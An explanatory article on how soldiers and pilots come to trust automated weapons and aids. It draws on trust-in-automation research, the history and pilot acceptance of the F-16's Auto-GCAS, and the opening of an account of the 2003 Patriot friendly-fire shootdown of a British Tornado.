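# How Soldiers and Pilots Come to Trust Autonomous Weapons and AI Teammates

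## What trust in a machine means and how it is measured

Psychologists and engineers study trust in automation to learn why people hand work over to machines and whether they are right to do so. In early experiments, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with a bonus at stake, and later ones have used drones, convoys and cockpits. The findings matter to armed forces because their machines already fly aircraft, guide missiles and recommend targets, and a mistake in any of these jobs can kill people. Soldiers and pilots often start out sceptical of such machines, and some end up depending on them. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a Georgetown University study of military AI, describes how people with too little trust leave a capable system unused and people with too much rely on it for work it cannot do.

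### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most researchers start from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that a machine will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that a person does not need trust when nothing is uncertain or nothing is at risk, because they have certainty and control.

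Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, namely how well it performs the task in the given conditions. It changes with those conditions. For example, a camera that tracks vehicles well at noon may track them badly in fog. Reliance is what a person does with the machine, such as leaving it in control or accepting its advice, regardless of how they say they feel about it.

People's stated trust in a machine can differ widely from how much they rely on it. In a hypothetical supply convoy, a soldier drives the lead truck and the trucks behind her follow without drivers. She rates her trust in them at two out of seven on a questionnaire, but she leaves the automation on for the whole route because she is watching for an ambush, working the radio, and has nobody to put in the other cabs. A second soldier rates the trucks at six but halts the convoy every few kilometres to check on them. Someone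 who saw only the questionnaires would wrongly expect the second soldier to rely on the automation more.

Experiments have sometimes found the same split between stated and behavioural trust. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which the two were closely related and two in which they diverged. The name "trust reliance paradox" for this divergence comes from one of those two studies.

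Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with the machine's trustworthiness. Overtrust means trusting the machine when one would do better without it, and undertrust means distrusting it when it would do better. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, or despite such evidence. Konaev and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into omissions, where people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and commissions, where people follow a wrong instruction. They describe a flight-simulator study that tested 25 pilots for both. The pilots missed 55% of the automation's failures, which included wrongly loaded altitudes. When a false alert indicated an engine fire while every other engine reading was normal, all 25 shut the engine down. Some readiness to obey the alarm is sensible, because ignoring a real fire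 is more dangerous than shutting down a healthy engine, but this does not excuse the omissions.

The opposite habit is algorithm aversion, which *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes as the premature distrust of automated outputs. In a case described by Love and colleagues, people searched photographs for a camouflaged soldier with help from an aid that was more accurate than they were. They could submit either their own answer or the aid's, and they preferred their own.

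### Three accounts of how trust forms

Lee and See say that trust in a machine can rest on what a person knows about its performance (how well it is doing), its process (how it works) or its purpose (why it was built). They adapted the scheme from a model of trust between people at work, in which the grounds were ability, integrity and benevolence. An army engineer might trust a mine-clearing robot because it found every mine last month, because she knows how its radar tells metal from rock, or because she knows its makers designed it for this kind of soil. Any of these reasons can fail while the others hold. If her unit moves to an area with different soil, the robot's record is still good, but what she knows about its process and purpose should make her wary.

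Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir sort trust by where it comes from. Dispositional trust is a general tendency to trust machines, which varies with age, personality and culture. Situational trust depends on the task, the surroundings and the person's state of mind. Learned trust comes from experience and includes both what a person believes about a system before first using it and what they come to believe while using it.

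The evidence on disposition is inconsistent. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70% of Chinese respondents and 25% of Americans said they trusted AI, but also an earlier study of attitudes to robots in which Americans were the most positive. Disposition also matters less as a person gains experience with a particular machine, according to Kohn and colleagues. The findings on situation and learning are more worrying for the military. People under high stress or juggling tasks tend to overtrust a machine's recommendations even when other signs contradict them, and combat involves both conditions. Experience does not always prevent overtrust. Skilled pilots and air traffic controllers who are used to reliable automation are worse at spotting a malfunction when the automation has control than when they have it themselves.

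Bonnie Muir, one of the first researchers to study trust in machines, described learned trust as developing in three stages. At first a person considers only predictability, or whether the machine behaves the same way each time. After more experience, including some in conditions where the machine might well have failed, the person judges it dependable. The last stage is faith, the belief that the machine will cope with situations in which the person has never seen it. Faith matters most in war, since no peacetime record covers everything an enemy may do. However, it probably does not always come last. Konaev and colleagues report that people often approach software advisers with high expectations and high initial trust, then lose too much of that trust after the first error. These people had something close to faith in the software before they learned how predictable it was.

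### A test for misplaced trust

None of these accounts gives a way to tell whether a particular person, at a particular moment, trusts too much. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, supply one. Their test needs three probabilities. P(auto) is the chance that the machine does the task correctly, P(manual) is the chance that the person does, and P(trust) is the person's own estimate of P(auto). In short form:

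Overtrust: P(trust) > P(manual) > P(auto)

Undertrust: P(trust) < P(manual) < P(auto)

Their experiment gives figures for a case of overtrust. Volunteers flew a simulated drone along a road and at each checkpoint chose whether to let the drone look for potholes or to inspect the image themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in fine weather but only 50% of the time once a storm began, while people who inspected the images themselves were still right about 86% of the time. A volunteer who still believed the drone was 90% reliable in the storm would fit the first formula, 0.90 > 0.86 > 0.50, and by relying on it would get about 36 fewer inspections right in every hundred.

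Many volunteers kept choosing the drone in the storm, even though an on-screen indicator showed its reliability throughout and thunder and darkness marked the change in conditions. Among the 28 who had no other warning, the share of manual inspections rose only from 15% to 22%, a difference that could easily be chance. In another group, volunteers who chose the drone in the storm then saw a short written warning that the choice might not be a good idea, and the group's manual share reached 63%. Displaying the drone's correct reliability was not enough to change what people did. However, the storm lasted only nine checkpoints and the volunteers never learned the correct answers, so the indicator might have had more effect in a longer trial.

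In a hypothetical case of undertrust, a gunner has an aid that distinguishes friendly from hostile vehicles in thermal images. The aid is right 95% of the time and the gunner 80%. After the aid makes one memorable mistake, she estimates that it is right only 60% of the time. Because that is below her own accuracy, she works alone and makes 15 fewer correct identifications in every hundred than she would by relying on the aid.

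The short form leaves out the person's opinion of their own skill, which the full version of Okamura and Yamada's first inequality includes. People decide whether to take over by comparing the machine with that opinion. Suppose the gunner correctly rates the aid at 95% but believes that she herself is right 97% of the time. She will work alone, although she would do better with the aid. The short formula registers no undertrust, since 0.95 is not less than 0.80. Her mistake is about her own skill, so information about how the machine works will not correct it. The test also counts no overtrust when a gunner thinks the aid is infallible, because she is wrong about the aid but still right to use it.

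The test requires knowing P(auto) under current conditions. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) applied the test to pilots aboard an aircraft that software flies in a dogfight and gave them a running estimate of their chance of winning, but that estimate proved hard to compute. The test also treats accuracy as the machine's only benefit, yet a pilot with three other jobs may sensibly hand over a task that she would do slightly better herself. Okamura and Yamada suggest allowing for this by multiplying P(manual) by a factor below one.

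### How trust moves with each success and failure

The test captures one moment. To follow trust over time, Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use the beta distribution, a standard way to represent a belief about a probability. The model keeps two running totals, *a* for successes and *b* for failures, and predicts

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed and usually larger amount to *b*. As an illustration, a person might start with *a* = *b* = 2, so that trust is 0.50, with each success adding 1 to *a* and each failure adding 3 to *b*.

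| Event | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 20 successes | 22 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 1 failure | 22 | 5 | 0.81 |
| 33 more successes | 55 | 5 | 0.92 |
| 1 more failure | 55 | 8 | 0.87 |

One failure erases the trust gained from roughly the last 13 successes, and the person needs 33 more successes to regain it. The second failure, in the last row, lowered trust by only four points, compared with ten for the first, because the totals were larger by then. A long history makes trust harder to change, which helps when a reliable machine fails occasionally but is dangerous when the machine has become unreliable without obvious signs.

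If the machine succeeds with a constant probability *r*, the unequal weights make trust in this example settle at *r* / (*r* + 3(1 − *r*)). For a machine that is right 90% of the time, trust settles at 0.75. If the trust score is the person's estimate of the machine's reliability, someone with these weights will underrate the machine however long they work with it. At 99% reliability, trust settles at 0.97, leaving only a small gap.

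Guo and Yang fitted the model to 39 participants who each worked through 100 trials with simulated drones and reported their trust after every one. Most behaved as the model describes. A failure lowered their trust more than a success raised it, and their trust fluctuated early and then steadied. But some participants' trust swung up and down throughout, and four reported almost no trust from start to finish, however the drones performed.

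Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, found the asymmetry less common. In their study, 51 people supervised a group of simulated robots searching for survivors. About 59% gained and lost trust at roughly similar speeds, 33% lost it quickly and regained it slowly, and 8% did the reverse. The two results can be reconciled, because Guo and Yang's drones gave a right or wrong answer on each trial, while the search robots only found survivors faster or slower, and a slow patch is milder than an error. Even in the 59%, poor performance had a stronger immediate effect on trust than good performance did. Trust is therefore slow to build and quick to break for many people, but a commander should not assume this of everyone in the unit.

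### What a clean record proves

Trust is hardest to calibrate when the user has never seen the machine fail. If the machine fails independently with probability *p* on each use, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the largest failure rate consistent with that record at the 95% level. For small *p* this is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

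Sixty flights without a failure therefore put an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate, or one failure in twenty flights. In the beta model above, the same sixty flights would raise the pilot's trust from 0.50 to 0.97. That is nearly certain, but the evidence is thin, since a machine that fails once in fifty flights still has a 30% chance of completing sixty without a failure. Lowering the bound to one failure in 10,000 flights would take 30,000 flights without a failure, or 150 years for one pilot flying 200 times a year.

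A crew's own experience can therefore justify trust about common failures, but hardly ever about rare ones, which in weapons are often the deadliest. Pooling experience helps, since a whole fleet may log 30,000 flights in a reasonable time. But the arithmetic holds only if every use happens under the same conditions, and flights over a training range are weak evidence of how a machine will perform in combat. Lee and See's process and purpose matter here because somebody who knows how a machine works can foresee a failure that nobody has yet seen.

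### What the measures catch and miss

Nobody can observe trust directly. Kohn and colleagues reviewed about thirty ways to infer it, and four of them matter most for soldiers and pilots.

| Measure | What researchers record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | How a person rates the machine, usually before or after a task | Changes during the task, and behaviour that departs from the rating |
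| Takeovers | When and how often a person takes control back | Mild distrust, and distrust in people too busy to act on it |
| Gaze | How often and how long a person looks at the machine's work | The reason for looking |
| Acceptance of advice | How often a person follows the machine, or how far they move towards it | Whether the advice was right, and whether the person already agreed |

Questionnaires are cheap and researchers can add them to almost any task, but they either interrupt the task or rely on memory afterwards. The most common kind in Kohn and colleagues' review was a scale that researchers had created for their own study, often a single question, which makes results hard to compare across studies. The best-known ready-made questionnaire is biased towards positive answers.

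Takeovers are a measure closer to what a commander cares about. People tend to prefer manual control but dislike switching to it, so a takeover suggests distrust strong enough to overcome that reluctance, and weaker distrust goes unrecorded. People also need more trust to leave a machine in control when the danger is greater, so the same takeover can come from a pilot who trusts the machine but is in danger or from a pilot who distrusts it in a safer situation.

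Researchers who use gaze to measure trust assume that people watch what they do not trust. They have used this measure mostly in automated cars, and more recently in flight. Gaze can be recorded continuously without interrupting the task. The measure works only where the machine's display or task occupies its own part of the view, and only while trust is at issue, since a pilot may look at a display simply because her job requires it. Heart rate and skin conductance could provide a similar continuous record, but Kohn and colleagues advise against relying on either as a main measure until researchers have validated them further.

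Researchers can count how often people accept advice, or measure how far people move towards it, which is called the weight of advice. If an analyst estimates that a depot holds 20 vehicles, the software suggests 40, and the analyst settles on 26, the weight is (26 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.3. Love and colleagues report the same average from earlier studies. An average can mislead, because an analyst who ignores the software seven times in ten and copies it the other three also scores 0.3, without ever weighing its advice against her own view. In Love and colleagues' experiment, 89 people made repeated judgements of colour, and most did blend the advice with their own judgement.

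Since each measure misses something, Kohn and colleagues recommend combining behavioural measures with self-report. Using both would have distinguished the two convoy soldiers, but would not have shown whether either soldier's judgement of the machine was right.

### Calibration and reliance are different things

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe that researchers define calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as separate concepts but measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people go along with the machine. An agreement count can't measure both. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. One operator accepts the 90 right ones and rejects the 10 wrong ones. Another accepts 80 right ones and all 10 wrong ones, and rejects 10 that were right. Both operators accepted 90 recommendations,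 but the second made 20 mistakes and the first made none.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, therefore ask for measures that check each decision against the correct answer, to show how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. They searched the literature from 2018 on and found only 22 studies of decisions with AI that met their criteria, which included using objective measures of this kind. Twenty of those studies used novices, so there is very little evidence about trained crews. Some work on calibration doesn't measure the machine's performance at all. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, for instance, relied on people's own judgement that their trust matched the system's performance, but an overtrusting person would presumably give the same answer as a well-calibrated one.

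Better scoring solves the problem only where a correct answer exists and somebody eventually learns it. Benk and Sokol argue that the idea of calibration suits well-defined problems and breaks down where the goals and possible outcomes are unclear. Military machines are used for both kinds of problem. Engineers can replay a flight and establish whether an aircraft was about to hit the ground. But whether a recommended target was the right one to strike may depend on what the commander was trying to achieve and on facts that nobody discovers after the strike.

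## The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system

A fighter pilot can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground, a crash that aviators call controlled flight into terrain. A hard turn can drain enough blood from the pilot's head to make her pass out. She can also lose track of which way is up or stare at a target for too long. *Auto GCAS*, a web page by F-16 manufacturer Lockheed Martin, cites US Air Force statistics attributing 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes.

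Since 2014 the Air Force has flown F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, which takes control from the pilot when a crash is imminent, steers the aircraft clear and then returns control. Pilots opposed the idea for years, but those whom researchers have since interviewed mostly trust it.

### A last-second recovery

Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe a cycle of five steps:

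1. The system uses the aircraft's navigation to place it on a digital map of the terrain.
2. It projects the aircraft's path forward over the map.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby ground from the aircraft's position and current manoeuvre.
4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If a collision is imminent, it flies a recovery and returns control as soon as the danger has passed.

The autopilot recovers the aircraft by rolling it abruptly upright and then pulling up at about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. According to Air Force Reserve Command, it starts the recovery the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile and keeps pulling until the aircraft is sure to clear the ground.

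Lockheed Martin describes a case in which a student pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre and the F-16 fell towards the ground. Auto-GCAS rolled the wings level and began to pull up. The student then came round and pulled harder. Both the student and the aircraft survived.

Pilots can override the system or switch it off. An unconscious pilot cannot switch it back on, so it can help only if the pilot decided to rely on it before anything went wrong.

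### Why it took thirty years

Engineers began work on Auto-GCAS in 1984 on an experimental F-16, and the system reached operational squadrons three decades later. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), an air-safety presentation that uses US Air Force slides, reports "fierce resistance from the pilot community" despite the lives at stake.

Pilots had some good reasons to resist. Earlier ground-warning systems had sounded so many unnecessary alarms that pilots turned them off. An unnecessary fly-up would be more dangerous than an unnecessary alarm because it would pull the aircraft out of an attack or an evasive turn, which could get a pilot killed in combat.

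Other objections had more to do with pilots' opinion of themselves. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues found that a number of test pilots thought the system would benefit their colleagues but that they were too good to need it. They also encountered the idea that ground collisions "weed out the weak", and some officials who decided on funding still believed that good pilots don't crash. The pilots who thought they didn't need the system were comparing it with themselves at their best, but it should be compared with a pilot who is unconscious or disoriented, whom even a mediocre machine would outperform.

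Pilot resistance explains only part of the delay. Until 1997 the Air Force treated Auto-GCAS as a support system for other tests, not a main line of research. The first version measured height with a radar altimeter and worked in only a limited range of flight conditions. Engineers added a digital terrain map between 1990 and 1992. By 1996 the money had run out, and they found a foreign partner in Sweden. In 1998 they tested a version that worked in the full range of flight conditions, but the Air Force did not field the system until 2014.

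According to Niedober and colleagues, a May 2003 memo changed the programme's fortunes. In it, the US Secretary of Defense told the armed services to halve their accidents. A Pentagon safety council studied the options for fighters in 2005 and 2006. It found that the rate of ground collisions had not fallen despite the warning systems the services had added, and that fighters could meet the target only with Auto-GCAS. The programme's advocates also began to present it as an improvement in combat capability, because combat systems often had a stronger claim on funds than safety systems.

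### Three rules in order of priority

The engineers designed the system to follow three rules, in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions.

Collision avoidance ranks last among the system's priorities because pilots can turn the system off. Suppose one design would prevent 98% of ground collisions when it is on, but interrupts pilots so often that 40% of them switch it off. It would prevent about 59% of collisions across the fleet. A design that prevents only 90% but never annoys pilots, so that they all leave it on, would prevent far more.

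Nuisance activations matter even more because saves are so rare. Lockheed Martin counts more than 600 F-16s with the system and 12 saves since late 2014, or about one a year. If each aircraft makes 200 flights a year, the fleet makes 120,000. If the system made one unnecessary fly-up in every thousand flights, pilots would experience 120 unnecessary fly-ups for each life-saving one. A pilot who flew 200 times a year would experience a nuisance activation about every five years and a save about every 600 years. Going by personal experience alone, almost every pilot would conclude that the system was useless.

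Because of this ranking, the system must wait before it starts a recovery. A later recovery is less likely to interrupt a pilot who is already in control, but it leaves less room for an error in the map or the navigation. The engineers needed to know how long the system could wait, which depended on pilots.

### The nuisance budget

In 1997 the American and Swedish team ran flight tests in which pilots flew toward terrain under different conditions and pulled up by hand when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated how anxious they had been when they pulled up, which let the researchers identify runs in which a pilot had accidentally pulled up sooner or later than intended.

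On any approach to the ground, there is a last moment when the aircraft's hardest recovery will just clear the terrain. Pilots in the tests did not consider a recovery a nuisance if it began no more than about 1.5 seconds before that moment. The team called this interval the nuisance budget.

A limit in seconds suits low-flying fighters better than the height above the ground that earlier designers had used, because the height an aircraft loses in a given time depends on how steeply it is descending. For example, an F-16 travelling at 230 metres a second (about 450 knots) loses about 170 metres in 1.5 seconds in a 30-degree dive, but only 30 metres in a 5-degree descent. A system set to act 170 metres above the last safe height would suit the dive but interrupt the shallow descent more than eight seconds before it needed to.

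The recovery also had to be aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre. A gentle recovery has to begin earlier, and pilots would have found it slow and premature. How hard an aircraft can pull depends on its aerodynamics, so engineers have to work out how aggressive the recovery should be for each type. According to Niedober and colleagues, the 1.5 seconds stays the same for all types.

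The same 1.5 seconds became the engineers' allowance for error. The system's estimates of the aircraft's position, the height of the ground and the course of the recovery are all inexact, so it has to start the recovery early enough to cover the combined error. If that required more than 1.5 seconds, the system would act before pilots thought it should.

The 1.5-second limit also ruled out using a better warning instead. Earlier research had found that even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to react to a warning and consistently begin a proper recovery, so a warning early enough to help comes at least half a second too early for the pilot to accept it. Niedober and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a ground-collision warning without nuisance alerts. An automatic system avoids this conflict because it does not have to wait for the pilot to react. Taking control from pilots,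 the feature they disliked most, therefore allowed the system to avoid interfering with their flying.

### What fifteen test pilots said

Before the system entered service, researchers surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots who had flown with it. The 14 men and one woman were aged 28 to 65 and had a median of two and a half years' experience with Auto-GCAS. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports four factors on which the pilots' trust depended, based on common themes in the transcripts.

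The rarity of nuisance activations mattered most to pilots' trust. Pilots told the interviewers that Auto-GCAS did not act sooner than they would have, and they became much more accepting of it once they stopped worrying that it would interfere. Reliability was the second most important factor. The engineers had designed the system to prevent up to 98% of the ground collisions in past accident records, and the test pilots had watched it perform in repeated trials.

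The pilots also valued the chevrons, two arrowheads that appear at the left and right of the head-up display, the glass on which a pilot reads flight information while looking ahead. The arrowheads move towards each other as a possible collision approaches and meet when the automatic pull-up begins. The pilot can therefore see what the system is about to do and has time to pull up first.

Finally, the pilots liked the manoeuvre because they had been trained to recover the same way, by rolling to wings level and pulling 5 g. A pilot who sees the aircraft start to roll upright near the ground can recognise a recovery and let it continue, whereas a cleverer escape that no human would fly might look like a malfunction and tempt her to fight it. The Arizona student, who woke in the middle of a pull-up and added to it, may also have benefited from this familiarity. But a familiar pull-up shows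 only that the system can fly a recovery, and the terrain map it relies on could still be wrong.

In Lee and See's terms, pilots could judge the system's performance from its trial record and get some grasp of its process from the chevrons and the familiar pull-up. The nuisance budget related to its purpose, since the engineers had built the system around what pilots would tolerate. Most pilots strongly agreed that they trusted the engineering and management teams, and some said this had raised their trust in Auto-GCAS before they flew it. They were also more inclined to believe a fellow pilot about a new technology than an engineer or a manager.

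Eleven of the pilots marked on a graph how much they trusted the system when they first encountered it and after they had experience with it. A diagonal line on the graph represented trust that matched the system's capability. Most pilots began well below the line and ended slightly below it. Koltai and colleagues call the remaining gap "healthy skepticism", which test pilots learn as part of their job. Trust among fifteen engineers who worked on the system changed in much the same way.

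This is limited evidence of good calibration because the pilots rated both their own trust and the system's capability, so an overtrusting pilot could have given the same ratings. The better evidence is that their trust rose as they saw the system tested at its limits, which few users of any machine get to see.

The pilots' willingness to give up control is more surprising. When asked to choose from a ten-level scale of automation, 65% picked level seven, where the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. Of the engineers, 80% chose the same level for themselves, and 46% predicted that pilots would choose it, more than predicted any other level.

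These findings can't separate the effects of the four influences, because every pilot had experienced all of them together. The pilots had also helped to develop the system, and Koltai and colleagues warn that this may have led them to judge it more favorably. Pilots in ordinary squadrons would get Auto-GCAS without having tested it by diving at a hillside.

### How trust reached the squadrons

Nhut Ho, one of the researchers behind the test-pilot interviews, later led a field study of operational F-16 pilots during the system's first year in service. In semi-structured interviews, the team asked pilots how they had formed their opinions of the system, how well they understood it, what stories they had heard about it and whether it had changed their flying. The pilots shared some of the test pilots' scepticism, but they generally trusted Auto-GCAS and gave the lives it had saved as a reason.

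They also tended to blame faults on hardware rather than on Auto-GCAS itself. This habit keeps them from losing trust in the software over failures it did not cause, and engineers would often agree with the diagnosis. But it could mislead a pilot in the air, because a faulty sensor may leave the aircraft without protection even if the software is working.

A separate online survey reached 142 operational F-16 pilots. Seventeen of them, about 12%, had experienced an activation, and the rest had formed their opinions without one. The survey linked trust to human and situational factors as well as to what pilots had learned, which is broadly consistent with Hoff and Bashir's scheme.

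*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) used answers from 142 pilots to test a standard model of why people adopt technology. Pilots who thought Auto-GCAS was useful were much more likely to use it. How easy they found it to use was only moderately related to how useful they thought it was, which makes sense for a system that needs no action from the pilot. The analysis shows which attitudes go together, but not whether believing the system was useful caused pilots to leave it on, or whether that belief was correct.

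For most of these pilots, the belief must have come from briefings and other people. Stories of saves are especially persuasive because they show the system working in a situation that pilots cannot safely rehearse. In September 2016, *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) drew attention to a head-up display video of the fourth confirmed save. The video shows the ground approaching, the aircraft rolling and the horizon returning while the pilot is unconscious. ASASI lists "visibility" among the things that fostered trust, along with transparency, repeated redesign and extensive interviews with pilots.

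Thousands of pilots can learn from one save something that would take a single pilot centuries to learn alone. A save shows that the system can work, which was one of the things sceptics had doubted. It is weaker evidence of how often the system works, since a handful of successes is compatible with a substantial failure rate. Even twelve successes in twelve attempts would rule out only failure rates above about 22%.

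False stories spread in the same way. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that Auto-GCAS had failed on an aircraft that crashed, though that aircraft never had the system. Some pilots mistakenly believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS. The researchers attributed this confusion to the military's love of acronyms, several systems with similar names, the programme's long history and possibly rumours from its opponents. A pilot who relies on other people's experience has no easy way to tell such stories from true ones.

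### What 1,670 fly-ups can prove

The reported record includes 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure, which is far stronger evidence of reliability than the saves. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below about 0.18%, or one in 557, with 95% confidence.

But the figure counts only the times the system acted. If Auto-GCAS should have pulled up and did nothing, there would be no fly-up to count. The designers estimate that it would have prevented up to 98% of past ground collisions, so it would have missed at least one in fifty. It could therefore complete every fly-up perfectly and still have a miss rate more than ten times the 0.18% bound.

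The count is also weak evidence of how the system performs in conditions that were rare while the saves accumulated. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, repeats the 98% estimate. In another account, AFRL says that Auto-GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. An enemy could jam the GPS signal. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that after the first saves, the test squadron at Edwards Air Force Base was still testing fixes for problems found in the field.

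### How many pilots it has saved

By the latest count, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) attributes this count to Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, who announced in December 2026 that Israel's F-16s would get the system. Lockheed Martin's page gives the same numbers, while AFRL gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Defence Blog reproduces a Lockheed Martin post from May 2020 that gives ten pilots and nine aircraft.

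| Count | Pilots | F-16s |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 (Jackman) | not given | 4 |
| May 2020 (Defence Blog) | 10 | 9 |
| Undated (AFRL) | 12 | 11 |
| December 2026 (NEWSru.co.il) | 13 | 12 |

These figures are consistent with a running total published on different pages at different times. Pilots outnumber aircraft by one, presumably because one of the F-16s was a two-seater.

The Air Force Safety Center and Lockheed Martin disagree about how many saves to count for the F-22, a single-seat stealth fighter with a different version of the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents, in 2016, 2020 and 2021. The Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only the one in Alaska in 2020 and says it is following guidance from defence safety officials. Including the F-22, the total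 saved is 14 pilots and 13 aircraft by Lockheed Martin's count, or 16 pilots and 15 aircraft by the Safety Center's.

Such disagreements are hard to avoid, because investigators can only call an activation a save by judging what would have happened without it. This is easy if the pilot was unconscious, but if the pilot was awake and had started to pull up, they must judge whether the pull would have been enough. A fly-up alone doesn't count as a save, and the 17 surveyed pilots who had experienced an activation already outnumber all the pilots the system has officially saved in F-16s.

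The total also leaves out any ground collisions that Auto-GCAS failed to prevent. Comparing collisions per flying hour before and after 2014 would better measure what the system has achieved. The military is still extending it to other aircraft. The Air Force began fitting it to the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week (2026) reports that the Navy will put it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

### Do pilots take more risks?

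A pilot who trusts Auto-GCAS might start to fly lower or harder, believing it will always intervene. Lyons and colleagues treat this as a serious possibility, since the engineers assumed that pilots would keep flying as before. Fighter pilots also look for any advantage over an opponent, and flying a few metres lower can give them one.

The chevrons add to the worry because they show how much margin remains, so a pilot could use them as a gauge and follow the terrain with the arrowheads almost touching. The test pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons should be on by default. Those who worked on the aircraft's development typically wanted them off, while those who tested it for operational use typically wanted them on so that pilots could see a fly-up coming and recover themselves first.

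Some evidence suggests that pilots' behaviour changes, but all of it comes from interviews with them. Three of the 15 test pilots said that having Auto-GCAS would change the way they flew, and one reported having flown lower more comfortably with it. In the first-year field study, Ho's team again concluded that the chevrons had the potential to change how operational pilots fly. Neither study measured altitude. Koltai and colleagues proposed comparing how low pilots flew in a simulator with and without the chevrons, but no results appear to have been published. Nobody has shown that the effect is common or that it has caused a crash.

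If Auto-GCAS prevents 98% of ground collisions, pilots would have to get into otherwise fatal trouble fifty times as often to cancel its benefit. But the 98% figure comes from accidents among pilots who had no such system. Pilots who deliberately flew at the edge of its margin would get into different kinds of trouble, which the system might handle less well.

Okamura and Yamada's test helps distinguish sensible trust from dangerous trust. An unconscious pilot has no chance of recovering alone, so leaving Auto-GCAS on is right even if it sometimes fails. An alert pilot who keeps a normal height will almost always avoid the ground without help. If she descends towards a ridge and leaves the pull-up to the machine, she relies on a system that its designers expect to miss some collisions, when she could almost certainly have avoided the ground herself. This is overtrust, even if her opinion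 of Auto-GCAS is the same as when she leaves it on in case she loses consciousness.

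## Patriot missile crews and the friendly-fire deaths of 2003

An unneeded Auto-GCAS activation in peacetime usually does no more than interrupt a turn, but a mistaken launch by the Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The Army Research Laboratory later concluded that the soldiers had trusted the system too much, largely because the Army had taught them to.

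### How a Patriot battery fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a control van in which two soldiers watch the radar screens. A battalion's command centre directs its batteries. Patriot's computer classifies each object the radar tracks as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) gives a ten-level scale of automation on which semi-automatic mode would be level five and automatic mode level six, one below the level most Auto-GCAS test pilots chose.

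John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to Safeguard, an American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. No friendly aircraft flew at that height, but Patriot covers the lower airspace where they do. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. Crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles came too fast for people to control each step of an interception. There were reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but the Army came out of the war convinced that automatic mode worked.

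### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, gives this sequence:

1. The pilot began to descend towards the base.
2. Patriot's computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile.
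3. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
4. The battery queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. No answer came.
5. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

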